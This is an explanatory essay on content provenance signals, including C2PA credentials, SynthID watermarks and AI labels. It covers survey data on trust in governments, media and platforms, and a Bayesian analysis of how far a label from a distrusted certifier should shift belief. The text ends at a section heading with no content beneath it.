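# Content provenance signals where the certifying institutions are distrusted

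## What is a provenance signal, and who vouches for it?

A provenance signal is any mark or statement attached to content that indicates where it came from or how it was made. The term covers the digital signature inside a photograph's file, the invisible watermark in an AI-generated picture, the "made with AI" tag under a video on a social network, and a ministry's announcement that a leaked recording is genuine. These signals have become more important because generative AI can produce convincing images and voices at almost no cost. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the risk that people will believe convincing fabrications or stop believing anything, including true evidence.

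Each signal depends on the word of a certifier, which may be a government, a platform, an AI company, a news publisher or a fact-checker. The certifier is sometimes obvious, but a signed news photograph has several certifiers represented by one small icon, and few readers could name them.

### From the camera to the reader

During the 2024 US elections, the news agency AFP tested a signing scheme on its own photographs. CEPIC's *AFP successfully tests a new technology* describes the stages. A prototype Nikon camera embedded a digital signature in the file when the photographer took the picture. AFP uploaded the original to a secure server, and its editors worked on a copy, which they captioned under the agency's guidelines. AFP added an invisible watermark before the edited picture went out on the news feed.

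Suppose a reader later finds this picture online, with a panel beside it that gives its history. To accept that history, she has to trust quite a few parties.

She has to trust Nikon that the camera signs only what its sensor captured and that nobody else has the signing key. But *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz et al., 2026) describes how Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-made image, after which Nikon revoked the camera's certificate. She also has to trust the maker of the editing software, since the list of edits contains whatever the software recorded. Finally, she has to trust AFP about the caption and the checks its staff made.

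A company called a certificate issuer attests that a given signing key belongs to Nikon or to AFP. The issuer may be the same company that built the camera. According to the photography blog PhotoWorkout, Canon issues the certificates for pictures signed in its own cameras and also runs the service that dates them. For the most widely used standard, an industry-led body called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) decides which issuers count. It keeps a trust list of issuers whose certificates a checking tool treats as trusted.

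The platform on which she sees the picture comes last. LinkedIn and YouTube display such records (C2PA, *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance*, 2026), but many other services lose them. A social network usually makes its own resized copy of each upload, and C2PA (2025) acknowledges that this routinely removes or corrupts the record. The reader then sees the picture without its record and cannot tell that it ever had one.

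### How a C2PA record works

C2PA calls its records Content Credentials. Each is a bundle of signed statements that travels with a file, and a checker can tell if anyone has tampered with it. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, uses a photograph to illustrate the procedure.

The camera's software first collects statements about the picture, called assertions in the standard, such as camera details or a thumbnail. Two assertions are required. One lists actions, such as "created", "edited" or "published", and the other ties the record to this particular file with a cryptographic hash. A hash function H turns a file of any length into a short string of digits. Changing a single bit of the file gives a very different string, and nobody can feasibly build a second file with the same string. The camera computes h = H(file) and stores h in the record.

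The software then gathers references to all the assertions into one structure, the claim, and signs it. The camera computes the signature from the claim with a private key, which stays secret. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the signature fits the claim, but nobody can produce such a signature from the public key alone. The camera writes the assertions, claim and signature into the image file as a single unit.

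A public key is only a number, so the reader needs a certificate to connect it to a name. The certificate uses the same format that web browsers rely on for secure sites, and in it the issuer attests that the key belongs to a certain company or device. Certificates expire, and a photograph may outlive its certificate by decades, so another party, the time-stamping authority, can sign a note that the record existed at a certain moment, when the certificate was still valid. Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* compares this party to a notary.

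When an editor opens the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program writes a new record and keeps the old one inside it as an "ingredient". A program that does not support the standard leaves a gap in the history, but C2PA holds that people can still rely on the most recent signer.

Checking goes through the same steps backwards. The checking tool recomputes the hash of the file it has received and compares it with the stored h. It tests the signature against the public key, then follows the certificate back to its issuer and looks for that issuer on the trust list. C2PA distinguishes the possible results like this:

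| Result | What the checker found |
|---|---|
| Valid | The record is intact and matches the file, but the signer's certificate may not come from an issuer on C2PA's trust list |
| Trusted | The record is intact and the signer's certificate comes from an issuer on the list |
| No Content Credentials found | The file came from a tool that does not write them, or something stripped them on the way |

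"Valid" is easy to misread here, since a stranger with a home-made certificate can also obtain it. The last row, on content without credentials, needs care too. C2PA advises people to treat such content cautiously, but by May 2026 only 54 products from 31 companies had passed its conformance programme, which certifies tools. Many honest photographs carry no record, so little can be inferred from a missing one.

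Other organisations can keep their own lists. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, maintains one for news publishers. IPTC's *Origin Verify verification tool* describes a checker that first confirms that the hashes match and then looks for the signer among verified publishers. IPTC reports that the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada were its first trial participants, and that France Télévisions now publishes its lunchtime and evening news programmes with a C2PA signature.

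A good result establishes less than the word "trusted" may suggest. As Golaszewski and colleagues read the specification, C2PA makes only two security claims: a checker can detect tampering with the record, and it can detect changes to certain parts of the file. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone, for example, leaves location data outside the protected region so that users can remove it for privacy, and the researchers altered the GPS position in a signed photograph without the checker detecting the change.

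They argue that C2PA does not reliably deliver even its two claims. The specification makes checking for revoked certificates optional. Months after Nikon's revocation, one Adobe tool still showed the signature on Horshack's AI image as valid, while another approved tool showed it as invalid. An attacker can also replace the time-stamp, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. Conversely, a genuine image from the Arizona Secretary of State's pilot programme passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although nobody had changed the file. C2PA's solution to expiry is to add a new time-stamp before the certificate expires, which works only if someone remembers to do it.

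Engineers can fix faults of this kind, and the coalition adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in version 2.3 of the specification. C2PA also says its credentials "do not provide value judgments" about whether provenance data is true, and it has no plan to remove this limit. A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key attached these statements to this file, and that the protected parts have not changed since. The honesty of the statements depends on the signer.

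### How a watermark works

A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content itself that a matching detector can find. The best documented system is Google DeepMind's SynthID, and *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works for pictures. After the image generator produces a picture in the ordinary way, a neural network called the encoder alters it too slightly for people to notice, adding a detectable pattern and a short string of bits. A second network, the decoder, estimates whether a picture contains the pattern, without access to the original.

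The decoder gives a statistical estimate, unlike a hash comparison, which shows either a match or no match, so its operator has to choose a threshold. In their benchmarks, Gowal and colleagues set the threshold so that the decoder wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of unmarked images, then measured how many marked ones it missed. At that false-positive rate, a platform that scanned a million unmarked photographs would wrongly flag about 1,000.

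A watermark can survive a screenshot, which destroys an embedded C2PA record. In *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) define a signal's durability as the probability that a checker who can find the signal in a file will still find it after a transformation drawn at random from those that files really undergo on their way to readers, such as compression, cropping or reposting. A durability of 0.9 means that the signal stays readable after nine in ten such transformations. The figure applies only to the distribution route on which it was measured, and it is a better guide to accidental damage than to attacks. Determined people can remove watermarks and sometimes forge them.

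Checking a watermark also requires a different kind of trust from checking a signature. Anybody can test a signature on their own computer with a public key. With a watermark, the AI company embeds the pattern and usually also holds the detector or supplies it to others. When Gowal and colleagues wrote in October 2025, only trusted testers could use Google's checking service. Google has since let anyone upload a picture to check for its watermark, first in its Gemini app (Google, *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*) and now also in its search engine and browser (Google DeepMind, *Google SynthID*), but users still rely on Google for the result. Restricting access to a detector has a security purpose. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) warn that attackers who can query a detector freely may learn from its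 replies how to defeat it.

OpenAI adopted the same watermark for its images in May 2026 and for audio in July, and combines it with C2PA records (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). Its public checking page covers only content from its own tools. When the page finds no signal, OpenAI draws no conclusion, because the image may have come from another company's generator or lost its marks.

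Companies can combine these methods. A watermark may hold only an identifying number, which a checker can use to retrieve the full C2PA record from an online store after a platform has stripped it from the file. A fingerprint can serve the same purpose. Software computes it from the picture's visible content and looks for a near match in a database. Fingerprint matches are approximate, and C2PA recommends that a person review them.

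### Labels, verdicts and official statements

The remaining signals need no cryptography, and most readers meet them far more often.

An AI label is a visible notice that content was made or altered with AI. A platform may apply one after finding a watermark or a C2PA record, or after running software that guesses from the pixels alone. It may also apply one only because the uploader declared the use of AI, and some governments now require or propose such declarations. Viewers usually can't tell from the label whether it is based on a signed record or only on the uploader's declaration.

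Fact-checkers, or platforms acting on their findings, use warning labels to mark an item's claim as false or disputed. Source labels, such as "state-affiliated media" or "foreign agent", describe the outlet or speaker and appear on everything the outlet publishes, accurate or not.

An authenticity label presents content as genuine and shows its source or history. The panel beside the AFP photograph would be one. Publishers can also label pictures they did not take. *Embedding transparency, enhancing trust* (Marcus, 2024) describes how the BBC signs material from sources who have no C2PA camera and attaches an account of its journalists' checks, such as comparing the location and weather with other evidence. The cryptography secures this account, which is itself ordinary journalism.

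The last kind of signal is the plain official statement, in which a police force or an election commission announces that a recording is real or forged. Often the public has no way to check the claim and can rely only on the institution's name.

The certifiers behind all these signals fall into a few types, and what a reader has to believe changes with the type.

| Certifier | Usual signals | What the reader has to believe |
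|---|---|---|
| Device or software maker | Signed record of capture or editing | The tool records what really happened, and the key is safe |
| Certificate issuer or trust-list keeper | Certificate, place on a list | It checked who holds each key, and it removes offenders |
| AI company | Watermark, signed record of AI generation | It marks its output and reports the detector's result honestly |
| News publisher | Signature, authenticity label | Its staff checked the item and described it fairly |
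| Platform | AI label, source label, display of records | It applies its rules evenly and does not drop records |
| Fact-checker | Warning label | The verdict follows from the evidence |
| Government | Official statement, signed media, source label | Officials are not using the signal to protect themselves |

### "This came from X", "AI made this", "this is true"

Readers easily confuse these three claims, and the icons do little to distinguish them. Jia and colleagues make it a principle to assess each claim separately, because evidence for one may have no bearing on another. A publisher's signature supports "this came from X", and a watermark supports "AI made this". If only one company uses that watermark, it also shows which company's tool was involved. Neither is direct evidence that what the content depicts or asserts is true. A newspaper can illustrate an accurate article with an AI-made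 picture, and an untouched photograph can accompany a lie. OpenAI tells users of its checking page that a positive result does not confirm that the content is accurate or presented in the right context.

Old footage presented as new is the most common trap. IPTC's *What is Media Provenance?* gives the example of an authentic video of electoral fraud, filmed ten years earlier in another country, being passed off as proof of fraud in a current election. A signed date and place would expose the deception, but only to viewers who look at them.

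Governments also sign video. The US Department of Defense displays Content Credentials on DVIDS, its public media library, so that visitors can check whether a clip came from the department and whether anyone has altered it since. Suppose a defence ministry in some country films its spokesman announcing that an air strike hit an empty depot, when the ministry's internal report names a family who died there. The camera signs the footage, the ministry signs the edited version, and the certificate issuer is on the trust list, so every checker displays "trusted". The provenance record is accurate even though the spokesman is lying. The ministry could also mislead viewers without saying anything false, by filming only the undamaged side of the street.

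Even here, the signature makes it hard for the ministry to dismiss its own clip later as a deepfake, and it protects the public from forged clips of a spokesman. But a person who wants to know who was in the depot still has only the ministry's word.

An honest certifier can also let false content through. When the BBC introduced its content credentials, it had to correct the footage on the launch page, according to BBC News' *Transparency tool launched by BBC Verify*. The video showed an incident at a cemetery in Haiti, but a social media user had added the sound of gunfire from an older, unrelated recording. The BBC muted the passage and published a correction. A viewer's confidence in the footage depends on whether she thinks the BBC usually catches such alterations and admits it when it doesn't.

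### Low trust and distrust

Young and colleagues state that validated provenance does not prove that content is true, and that how far people should trust the content depends on how far they trust the signer. So the effect of a signal will vary with the reader's opinion of the certifier, and a poor opinion can take two forms.

Low trust is doubt about a certifier's reliability, while distrust is the expectation that the certifier will mislead. A reader with low trust in a ministry thinks that its press office is careless, or knows too little to judge it. A distrusting reader thinks that the press office is competent and intends to deceive her. The difference matters because better procedures and stronger cryptography address worries about carelessness but not about motive. A distrusting reader might even see a more polished seal as a more polished deception. A person can also hold different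 attitudes towards different parts of the chain. For example, she may have no objection to Nikon, doubt AFP and be sure that the platform is trying to manipulate her.

Engineers have mostly worked on whether provenance signals survive compression and attack. Young and colleagues, for instance, leave detailed study of how people respond for later work. Early evidence from users comes largely from people likely to trust the certifier. When the BBC surveyed people who saw its content credentials, the response was very positive, according to IPTC, but these were visitors to the BBC's own website, who presumably think better of the BBC than those who stay away. The harder question is whether a provenance signal can persuade someone who expects its certifier to mislead. Some experiments test this directly. Much of the other evidence concerns related cases, such as readers with merely low trust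 or labels from a certifier that nobody much dislikes, and it supports only an inference.

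## Which institutions are distrusted, and where?

Pollsters usually ask how far people trust the government, the news or the courts in general. They rarely ask whether people would believe a signature on a photograph or a ministry's verdict on a leaked recording. The general answers show roughly where people would doubt a certifier, but most polls do not separate low trust from distrust.

The OECD's regular survey measures trust in government with a rating that doesn't distinguish people who think ministers are incompetent from people who think they lie. *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) reports results from adults in 33 member countries, mostly rich democracies, and five candidate countries, surveyed mostly online and mostly between September and November 2025. People rated their trust in the national government from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). The OECD counts an answer of 6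 or more as high or moderately high trust and an answer of 4 or less as low or no trust. On average across the member countries, 40 per cent fell in the upper group and 43 per cent in the lower.

Many people in that group probably distrust their government because they suspect its motives. Only 32 per cent of people thought it likely that their government would refuse a corporation's demand for a policy that could harm society. Among those who named corruption as one of their country's three main problems, 56 per cent had low or no trust in the government and 28 per cent trusted it. These are correlations, but they suggest that many doubters would still distrust a ministry that improved its signing procedures.

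The communications firm Edelman comes closer to separating the two attitudes by scoring institutions for both competence and ethics. Edelman (2026) interviewed nearly 34,000 people online in 28 countries in October and November 2025, and business scored higher than government, the media and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) on both. Its blunter headline question asks how much people trust each institution "to do what is right" on a nine-point scale, and Edelman counts the top four points as trust. It labels scores below 50 "distrust" in its charts, even though many people outside the top four points may have no strong opinion.

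### Governments and election bodies

The OECD average is 40 per cent, but the share of adults who trust the national government is 62 per cent in Switzerland, 22 per cent in France and 16 per cent in Bulgaria. It is at least half in only eight of the 38 countries surveyed. In Greece it fell from 32 to 24 per cent in two years, and the Greek news site ot.gr (2026) puts the share with low or no trust at 64 per cent. The United States did not take part, but the Partnership for Public Service, an American non-profit, put the identical question to the public there in spring 2026. Its *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* reports that 27 per cent said they trusted the federal government, which would place the country 31st out of 39.

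Afrobarometer, a research network, interviews people face to face in the language they choose. Its analysis of 39 countries drew on 53,444 interviews, according to Africa Uncensored's *Africans are losing faith in political institutions* (2025). In that analysis, 46 per cent of respondents trusted their president "somewhat" or "a lot" and 37 per cent trusted parliament. Afrobarometer's *Across Africa, public trust in key institutions and leaders is weakening* reports that only religious leaders (66 per cent), the army (61) and traditional leaders (56) had majority trust.

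Election bodies are the natural certifiers when a forged recording of a candidate appears before a vote. Afrobarometer's *Africans want elections but don't trust electoral management bodies* (2026) reports that only 38 per cent trusted theirs across 38 countries. Average trust is similar in Latin America but varies widely by country. Latinobarómetro polled 17 countries there between August and October 2024 (Mediabanco, 2024). Overall, 34 per cent had a lot of or some trust in their country's electoral institution, ranging from 16 per cent in Honduras to 60 per cent in Chile and Uruguay (Latinobarómetro, 2024).

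In Chile, 33 per cent trusted the government. A Chilean who dismisses a ministry's denial of a leaked recording might still accept the same denial from the electoral service. In Honduras, where 15 per cent trusted the government, a denial from the electoral body would convince hardly any more people than one from a ministry.

### News organisations and fact-checkers

The broadest recent figures on news come from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, which asks people whether they generally trust the news. According to the CEU Democracy Institute's *HUNGARY* (2026), the Reuters Institute's 2026 report puts average trust at 37 per cent across 48 countries. Hungary came last at 17 per cent, down five points from the year before. The OECD's figure for trust in news media across its member countries is 40 per cent, and national figures range from 19 per cent in Greece to more than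 60 per cent in Finland.

These shares are an uncertain guide to whether people would trust a publisher's signature, because a signature names a particular publisher. A Hungarian who distrusts "the news" may believe the one site she reads every morning, and someone who trusts the press in general may distrust the outlet that signed the picture.

Survey results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the OECD survey, 52 per cent of Mexicans trusted the news media. In the Latinobarómetro survey a year earlier, 30 per cent trusted television and 30 per cent trusted the written press. The OECD's Mexican sample covered only adults in towns and cities, but the wording probably explains more of the difference. Latinobarómetro asked whether people trusted the media to work "to improve our quality of life", and a person can think a newspaper is accurate without believing that.

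A similar caution applies to survey data on trust in government in Japan. The OECD changed its Japanese term for "national government" between 2021 and 2025 because many people had given neutral answers or none. The new term refers to the state's administrative bodies. Trust rose by 22 points between the two surveys, but it is unclear how much of the rise came from the new term. The name on an official label may matter in the same way, since "Ministry of the Interior" and "the government" may bring different things to mind for the same reader.

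Trust in fact-checkers is the hardest to gauge of any certifier's. The OECD, Edelman and Latinobarómetro all leave them off their lists of institutions, so they have no cross-national figure comparable to those for governments and news. Some fact-checkers work in newsrooms and others run NGOs, and Edelman scores both sectors. NGOs scored 17 for ethics in its latest poll, below business for the first time. But general scores for NGOs or the media are a poor substitute, because people usually encounter a fact-checker through a verdict on a particular politician, and their opinions of fact-checkers may therefore follow party loyalty much more closely than their opinions of charities do.

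### Platforms, AI companies and regulators

There is less evidence about trust in platforms than about trust in governments. Latinobarómetro began asking about social networks in 2023. In 2024, 34 per cent of Latin Americans had a lot of or some trust in them and 63 per cent had little or none. Trust was lowest in Brazil, at 23 per cent. Respondents could have been thinking of the companies, the strangers who post there or their own relatives, and only trust in the companies bears on whether they would believe the companies' AI labels.

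Polls on AI companies mostly ask about the technology. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* describes a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, carried out with the consultancy KPMG from November 2024. Jersey Finance's *Global Study* reports that 46 per cent were willing to trust AI systems. But a person could easily be willing to rely on an AI system without believing that its maker will report a watermark honestly, or vice versa.

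Trust in chatbots is relevant here because Google's Gemini app can also check for watermarks. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* cites the Reuters Institute's finding that a fifth of people worldwide trust the answers of AI chatbots, compared with 6 per cent in the UK. The question was about chatbots in general, so a British user might still accept a plain result from a watermark detector. But a user who has heard that chatbots invent things would need some way to tell whether the app is reporting a detector's result or guessing.

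Where a law requires AI labels, readers also depend on the regulator who enforces it. In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted their own country to regulate the use of AI effectively. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* reports that a median of 55 per cent had "a lot of" or "some" trust. The share was 89 per cent in India, where 71 per cent answered "a lot", and 22 per cent in Greece.

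Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports that a median of 53 per cent of people trust the European Union to regulate AI, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. But The National (2025) reports that people in Indonesia, South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria were more likely to trust China than the United States. This matters for provenance signals because the companies that run the most widely used watermarks and the largest platforms are American. Users in Nairobi and Berlin could see the same American label and have different suspicions about who stands behind it.

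### Six patterns

Trust in one institution poorly predicts trust in another. The table gives the percentage of adults who trust each institution. The first five rows come from the 2025 OECD survey. Venezuela did not take part, so its row comes from Latinobarómetro's 2024 poll. That poll used a different scale, so differences within a row are more reliable than differences between Venezuela and the other rows.

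| Country | Government | News media | Police | Courts | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 51 | 34 | 47 | 41 | Government ahead of the media |
| Netherlands | 39 | 53 | 73 | 70 | Media and courts ahead of the government |
| France | 22 | 33 | 65 | 45 | Very low trust in government, high trust in the police |
| Mexico | 53 | 52 | 61 | 51 | Moderate trust in all four |
| Bulgaria | 16 | 21 | 25 | 20 | Little trust in anyone |
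| Venezuela | 19 | 37 (television) | 22 | 19 | Social networks (41) ahead of every state body |

People in these countries would probably respond quite differently to the same provenance signal. Suppose a fake video of an army attack on civilians spreads in each country, and both the government and the leading newspapers label it false. In South Korea, more people would initially be inclined to trust the government's label than the newspapers' label, and in the Netherlands the reverse would be true.

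In France, trust in the police is 43 points higher than trust in the government, so a police statement could reach many people who ignore the government. The French also trust their local government more than the national one, by 52 per cent to 22. People in most surveyed countries also trust local government more, but by a smaller margin. A label signed "Government of France" might therefore be the least trusted option available to a French official, even if a town hall or police prefecture would say the same thing.

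Venezuela comes closest to having a distrusted government alongside trusted foreign platforms. Venezuelans trust social networks more than the state, but only 41 per cent trust them, and 56 per cent have little or no trust in them. Trust in the church is higher than in either, at 62 per cent.

In Bulgaria, only 36 per cent of people trust the armed forces, the most trusted institution on the OECD's list there, and 29 per cent trust international organisations. A ministry looking for a more trusted institution to countersign its label would have few options among the usual candidates.

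### Trust figures from authoritarian states

Edelman's index averages the percentages of people who trust business, government, the media and NGOs. China and the United Arab Emirates tie for the highest score, at 80, while Japan has the lowest, at 38, followed by France at 42. Taken literally, the ranking implies that official provenance signals would persuade people most easily in one-party states and monarchies. Reported trust in the media is also higher on average in non-democracies than in democracies.

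Some of this trust is surely sincere. India and Indonesia, which hold competitive elections, also score above 70, so high scores do not depend on repression. Edelman's online interviews leave out people without internet access, who can be numerous in poorer countries and hold different views. But a better sample would not remove the difficulties that authoritarian rule adds.

People may hide their views. Someone who doubts her government has little to gain from telling a stranger so, and perhaps a job to lose. A small calculation shows how far this could distort a result. Let *t* be the share who really trust the government and *c* the share of the others who pretend to. The poll then reports

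reported trust = *t* + *c* × (1 − *t*).

If a poll reports that 80 per cent of people trust the government and no doubters are pretending, actual trust is 80 per cent. If half of the doubters are pretending, actual trust is 60 per cent, and if six in ten are, it is 50 per cent. These cases can't be distinguished from the published figure because the poll does not measure how many doubters pretend.

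Researchers can estimate hidden views with a list experiment. They give a random half of the sample four harmless statements and ask each person how many apply to them, but not which ones. The other half gets the same question with a fifth statement added, "I trust the government". If the average count is 2.1 in the first group and 2.7 in the second, about 60 per cent of people trust the government. The method needs large samples, and the big international trust polls ask directly instead.

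"The media" may also mean something different under censorship. Where the state controls television and newspapers, a question about trust in the media is partly a question about the regime. If the regime's supporters trust those outlets and its critics do not, a national average describes neither group well, and it rises with the share of supporters in the sample.

The polls also omit some of the most useful questions in such places. Edelman's scores for competence and ethics could help separate low trust from distrust, but Edelman did not collect them in China and Thailand.

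Reported trust in government is not always high under authoritarian rule. Latinobarómetro's report describes Venezuela as a dictatorship, yet only 19 per cent of Venezuelans told its interviewers that they trusted the government. Fear of speaking out evidently varies, or the discontent there was too strong to hide. Under such a government, a low figure is easier to interpret than a high one, because people have reason to overstate their trust and little reason to understate it.

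### Low average trust and divided trust

Even when people answer honestly, national shares don't show whether the same people trust different institutions. Two countries of 100 people could each have 40 who trust the government and 40 who trust the main newspaper, giving them identical rows in every trust table. In the first, the same 40 people might trust both, leaving 60 who trust neither. In the second, the two groups might not overlap, leaving only 20 who trust neither.

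If the government labels a video as fake, 40 people in each country hear this from an institution they trust. If the newspaper then adds its own label, that number stays at 40 in the first country, where the same 40 people trust both institutions. It rises to 80 in the second country, where the newspaper is trusted by a different 40 people.

We cannot tell from published figures which of these a real country resembles, but the figures do set limits. The share of people who trust at least one of two institutions is at least the larger of the two individual shares and at most their sum. For government and news media, the OECD's figures give a range of 53 to 92 per cent in the Netherlands, 33 to 55 per cent in France and 21 to 37 per cent in Bulgaria. At least 63 per cent of Bulgarians therefore do not report trust in either, so labels from both would leave most of them without a certifier they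 trust.

In Edelman's latest poll, seven in ten people worldwide were hesitant or unwilling to trust people with different values or information sources, and this reluctance was strongest in rich countries such as Japan, Germany and the UK (Communicate, *Public trust declines as economic anxiety deepens, survey finds*). DiResta (2026), in *Crisis of Trust 2026*, sees the depth of this split as new in Edelman's long series of polls, and notes that people also encounter less information from the other side than before. Edelman asked about trust in other people, so the poll is indirect evidence about certifiers. But if people distrust anyone who relies on other sources, they will probably also distrust a label from one of those sources.

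In the 2025 Pew survey, 44 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI and 47 per cent did not. Inside Telecom's *Nobody Trusts Anyone to Regulate AI, Research Finds* reports that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to express confidence. Part of the audience would see a label required by a federal agency as partisan from the start.

Where most people have similarly low trust in the certifying institutions, a label will probably have little effect, and that effect will be similar across the population. The useful remedy would be a certifier from outside the usual institutions, or evidence that people can check for themselves.

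In a divided country, a label may work well on one half of the public and fail or even backfire on the other. If it lowered belief in a fake video by ten points among people who trust the certifier and raised it by ten points among an equal number who distrust it, the average effect would be zero. An experimenter who reported only that average would miss that the label had driven the two halves 20 points apart. A platform that picks a single fact-checker in such a country also appears to take sides, which it would not in a uniformly sceptical country. A joint label from certifiers trusted by opposing camps would probably work better in a divided country, if the certifiers can agree on one.

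Government certifiers have a further weakness in divided countries, because elections replace the people in charge of them. In South Korea, trust in the government rose from 37 to 51 per cent between 2023 and 2025. Latinobarómetro recorded a sharper swing in Panama, where approval of the government rose from 22 per cent in 2023 to 80 per cent in 2024, an election year. Approval is more volatile than trust, but a government's signature on a video stays valid even when public opinion of the government changes this much. After a close election, the people who believe a ministry's labels could be largely different from those who believed them before.

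## How much should a label count if you distrust its issuer?

Polls measure roughly how many people distrust a ministry or a newspaper, but not how much those people should discount its label. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, offers an answer. Readers don't do this calculation as they scroll through a news feed, but the rule gives a standard to compare them against. It also replaces the vague question of whether a reader trusts the certifier with the definite question of how often she thinks it would put its label on a fake.

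### The likelihood ratio

Suppose a certifier puts an authenticity label on 80 per cent of the genuine videos it examines and, if it is honest, mistakenly labels 2 per cent of the fakes. A reader finds a labelled video that she would otherwise have thought as likely to be genuine as fake. Out of 1,000 genuine videos and 1,000 fakes, an honest certifier would label 800 of the genuine ones and 20 of the fakes. Since 800 of those 820 labelled videos are genuine, she should be about 98 per cent sure that hers is genuine if the certifier is honest.

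The likelihood ratio expresses the strength of the label in one number. It is the share of genuine items that get the label divided by the share of fakes that do, here 80 ÷ 2 = 40. Bayes' rule then takes one multiplication:

odds after the label = odds before the label × likelihood ratio.

Her odds were 1 to 1, so they become 40 to 1, which is again 98 per cent. If the video had looked dubious and she had started at 10 per cent (odds of 1 to 9), the same label would have raised her odds to 40 to 9, or 82 per cent. A ratio of 1 would leave her belief unchanged, and a ratio below 1 would lower it.

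Now suppose that the certifier may be captured, meaning that whoever controls it decides what gets a label, regardless of the truth. A captured certifier labels 80 per cent of genuine items and 80 per cent of fakes. If the reader puts the chance of capture at *k*, the share of fakes that she should expect to carry the label is

(1 − *k*) × 2% + *k* × 80%.

| Chance of capture | Fakes she expects to carry the label | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the label, starting from 50% |
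|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 40 | 98% |
| 10% | 9.8% | 8.2 | 89% |
| 50% | 41% | 2.0 | 66% |
| 100% | 80% | 1 | 50% |

Even a 10 per cent chance that the issuer has been captured cuts the label's likelihood ratio by four-fifths. A reader who started at 50 per cent hardly notices, because the label still takes her to 89 per cent, which feels like confidence. With a video she already doubted, she would notice, because the same suspicion leaves her at 48 per cent instead of 82.

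Better procedures can't raise the likelihood ratio above 1 ÷ *k*, even if the honest certifier never makes a mistake. For a reader who thinks capture is as likely as not, perfecting the process would raise belief from 66 to 67 per cent. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) show more generally, in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, that as evidence from a partly reliable source gets stronger, belief levels out below certainty.

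A distrusted label also counts for less when honest publishers seldom use it. Suppose it appears on only 8 per cent of genuine items and 0.2 per cent of fakes under an honest certifier, while a captured certifier labels at the same rate as before. The honest ratio is still 40, but a reader who puts capture at 10 per cent now ends at 65 per cent instead of 89, because a label that honest people seldom use is more likely to have come from the propagandist. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, prove that this sensitivity to rarity distinguishes limited trust from complete trust. Their example is a text message asking for money, which looks more like a scam when it comes from a sibling who hardly ever texts. They also cite an experiment by Saeed in which people changed their beliefs less, on average, when a signal was rarer but had the same likelihood ratio. Content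 Credentials could be less persuasive for this reason while few honest photographs carry them, if readers think that propagandists adopted them sooner.

### Incompetent, captured and hostile certifiers

A reader may doubt a certifier because she thinks it is incompetent, which is low trust, or because she thinks it is captured or hostile, which is distrust. When she calculates how much a label should count, the two differ only in which items she expects to carry it.

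| What the reader believes about the certifier | Genuine items labelled | Fakes labelled | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the label, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and careful | 80% | 2% | 40 | 98% |
| Incompetent | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| Captured | 80% | 80% | 1 | 50% |
| Hostile | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 33% |

An incompetent certifier's label is weak evidence, and training or stronger cryptography could raise it most of the way from 80 to 98 per cent. A captured certifier's label is no evidence at all. A hostile certifier wants people to believe fakes and doubt genuine items, so its label should make the reader more suspicious.

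Few certifiers would be hostile in this strict sense for long, because anyone who understood the pattern could reverse the labels. A manipulator does better by imitating an honest certifier and applying whatever label helps, true or false. Noor and Yang's "strategic sender" targets only people who take statements at face value, and always reports what it wants them to believe. The harm therefore falls mainly on unsuspecting readers. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) cites an experiment by Hameleers and Marquart in which malicious misinformation labels made people doubt authentic content.

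Philosophers disagree about whether the worst kind of source is useless or misleading. In Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's model, an unreliable witness in effect flips a coin, so a sensible listener ignores the report. Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere allow a witness to be "anti-reliable", so that the listener should believe the opposite. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) tested which model people follow. Ninety-nine volunteers, mostly recruited through Lund University's mailing lists, rated how convincing a claim was from 0 to 10, then rated it again after learning who had made it. For example, either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict might claim that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. Reliable speakers raised the rating by 1.8 points on average, and unreliable speakers lowered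 it by 0.7. In a repeat with 79 online workers, reliable speakers raised it by 2.2 and unreliable speakers lowered it by 1.7.

The falls fit Olsson and Angere better, but I hesitate to read much hostility into them. People may have given the bare claim some credit at first because they assumed an ordinary person or the experimenter vouched for it. Learning that the source was poor would then remove that credit without persuading them that the claim was false. A drug addict talking about cough remedies also lacks the motive to deceive that a distrusting reader sees in a ministry.

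Other experiments support the idea that people weigh a message and its source together. Hahn and colleagues asked 97 sixth-form students how convinced someone should be of claims such as that a drug was safe. The evidence was either one experiment or fifty, reported in either the journal *Science* or a circular email. Students gave higher ratings to stronger evidence and to the better source, and the gain from fifty experiments was larger when the source was good, as Bayes' rule predicts when evidence strength and source quality multiply. *The appeal to expert opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) models an expert's knowledge and trustworthiness separately, much like the split between incompetence and capture. People's ratings broadly matched the model's predictions. The participants were judging invented disputes in which they had no stake, so the results show that people can reason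 this way, but are weaker evidence that they do so when the source is a politician they hate.

### How a label changes trust in the certifier

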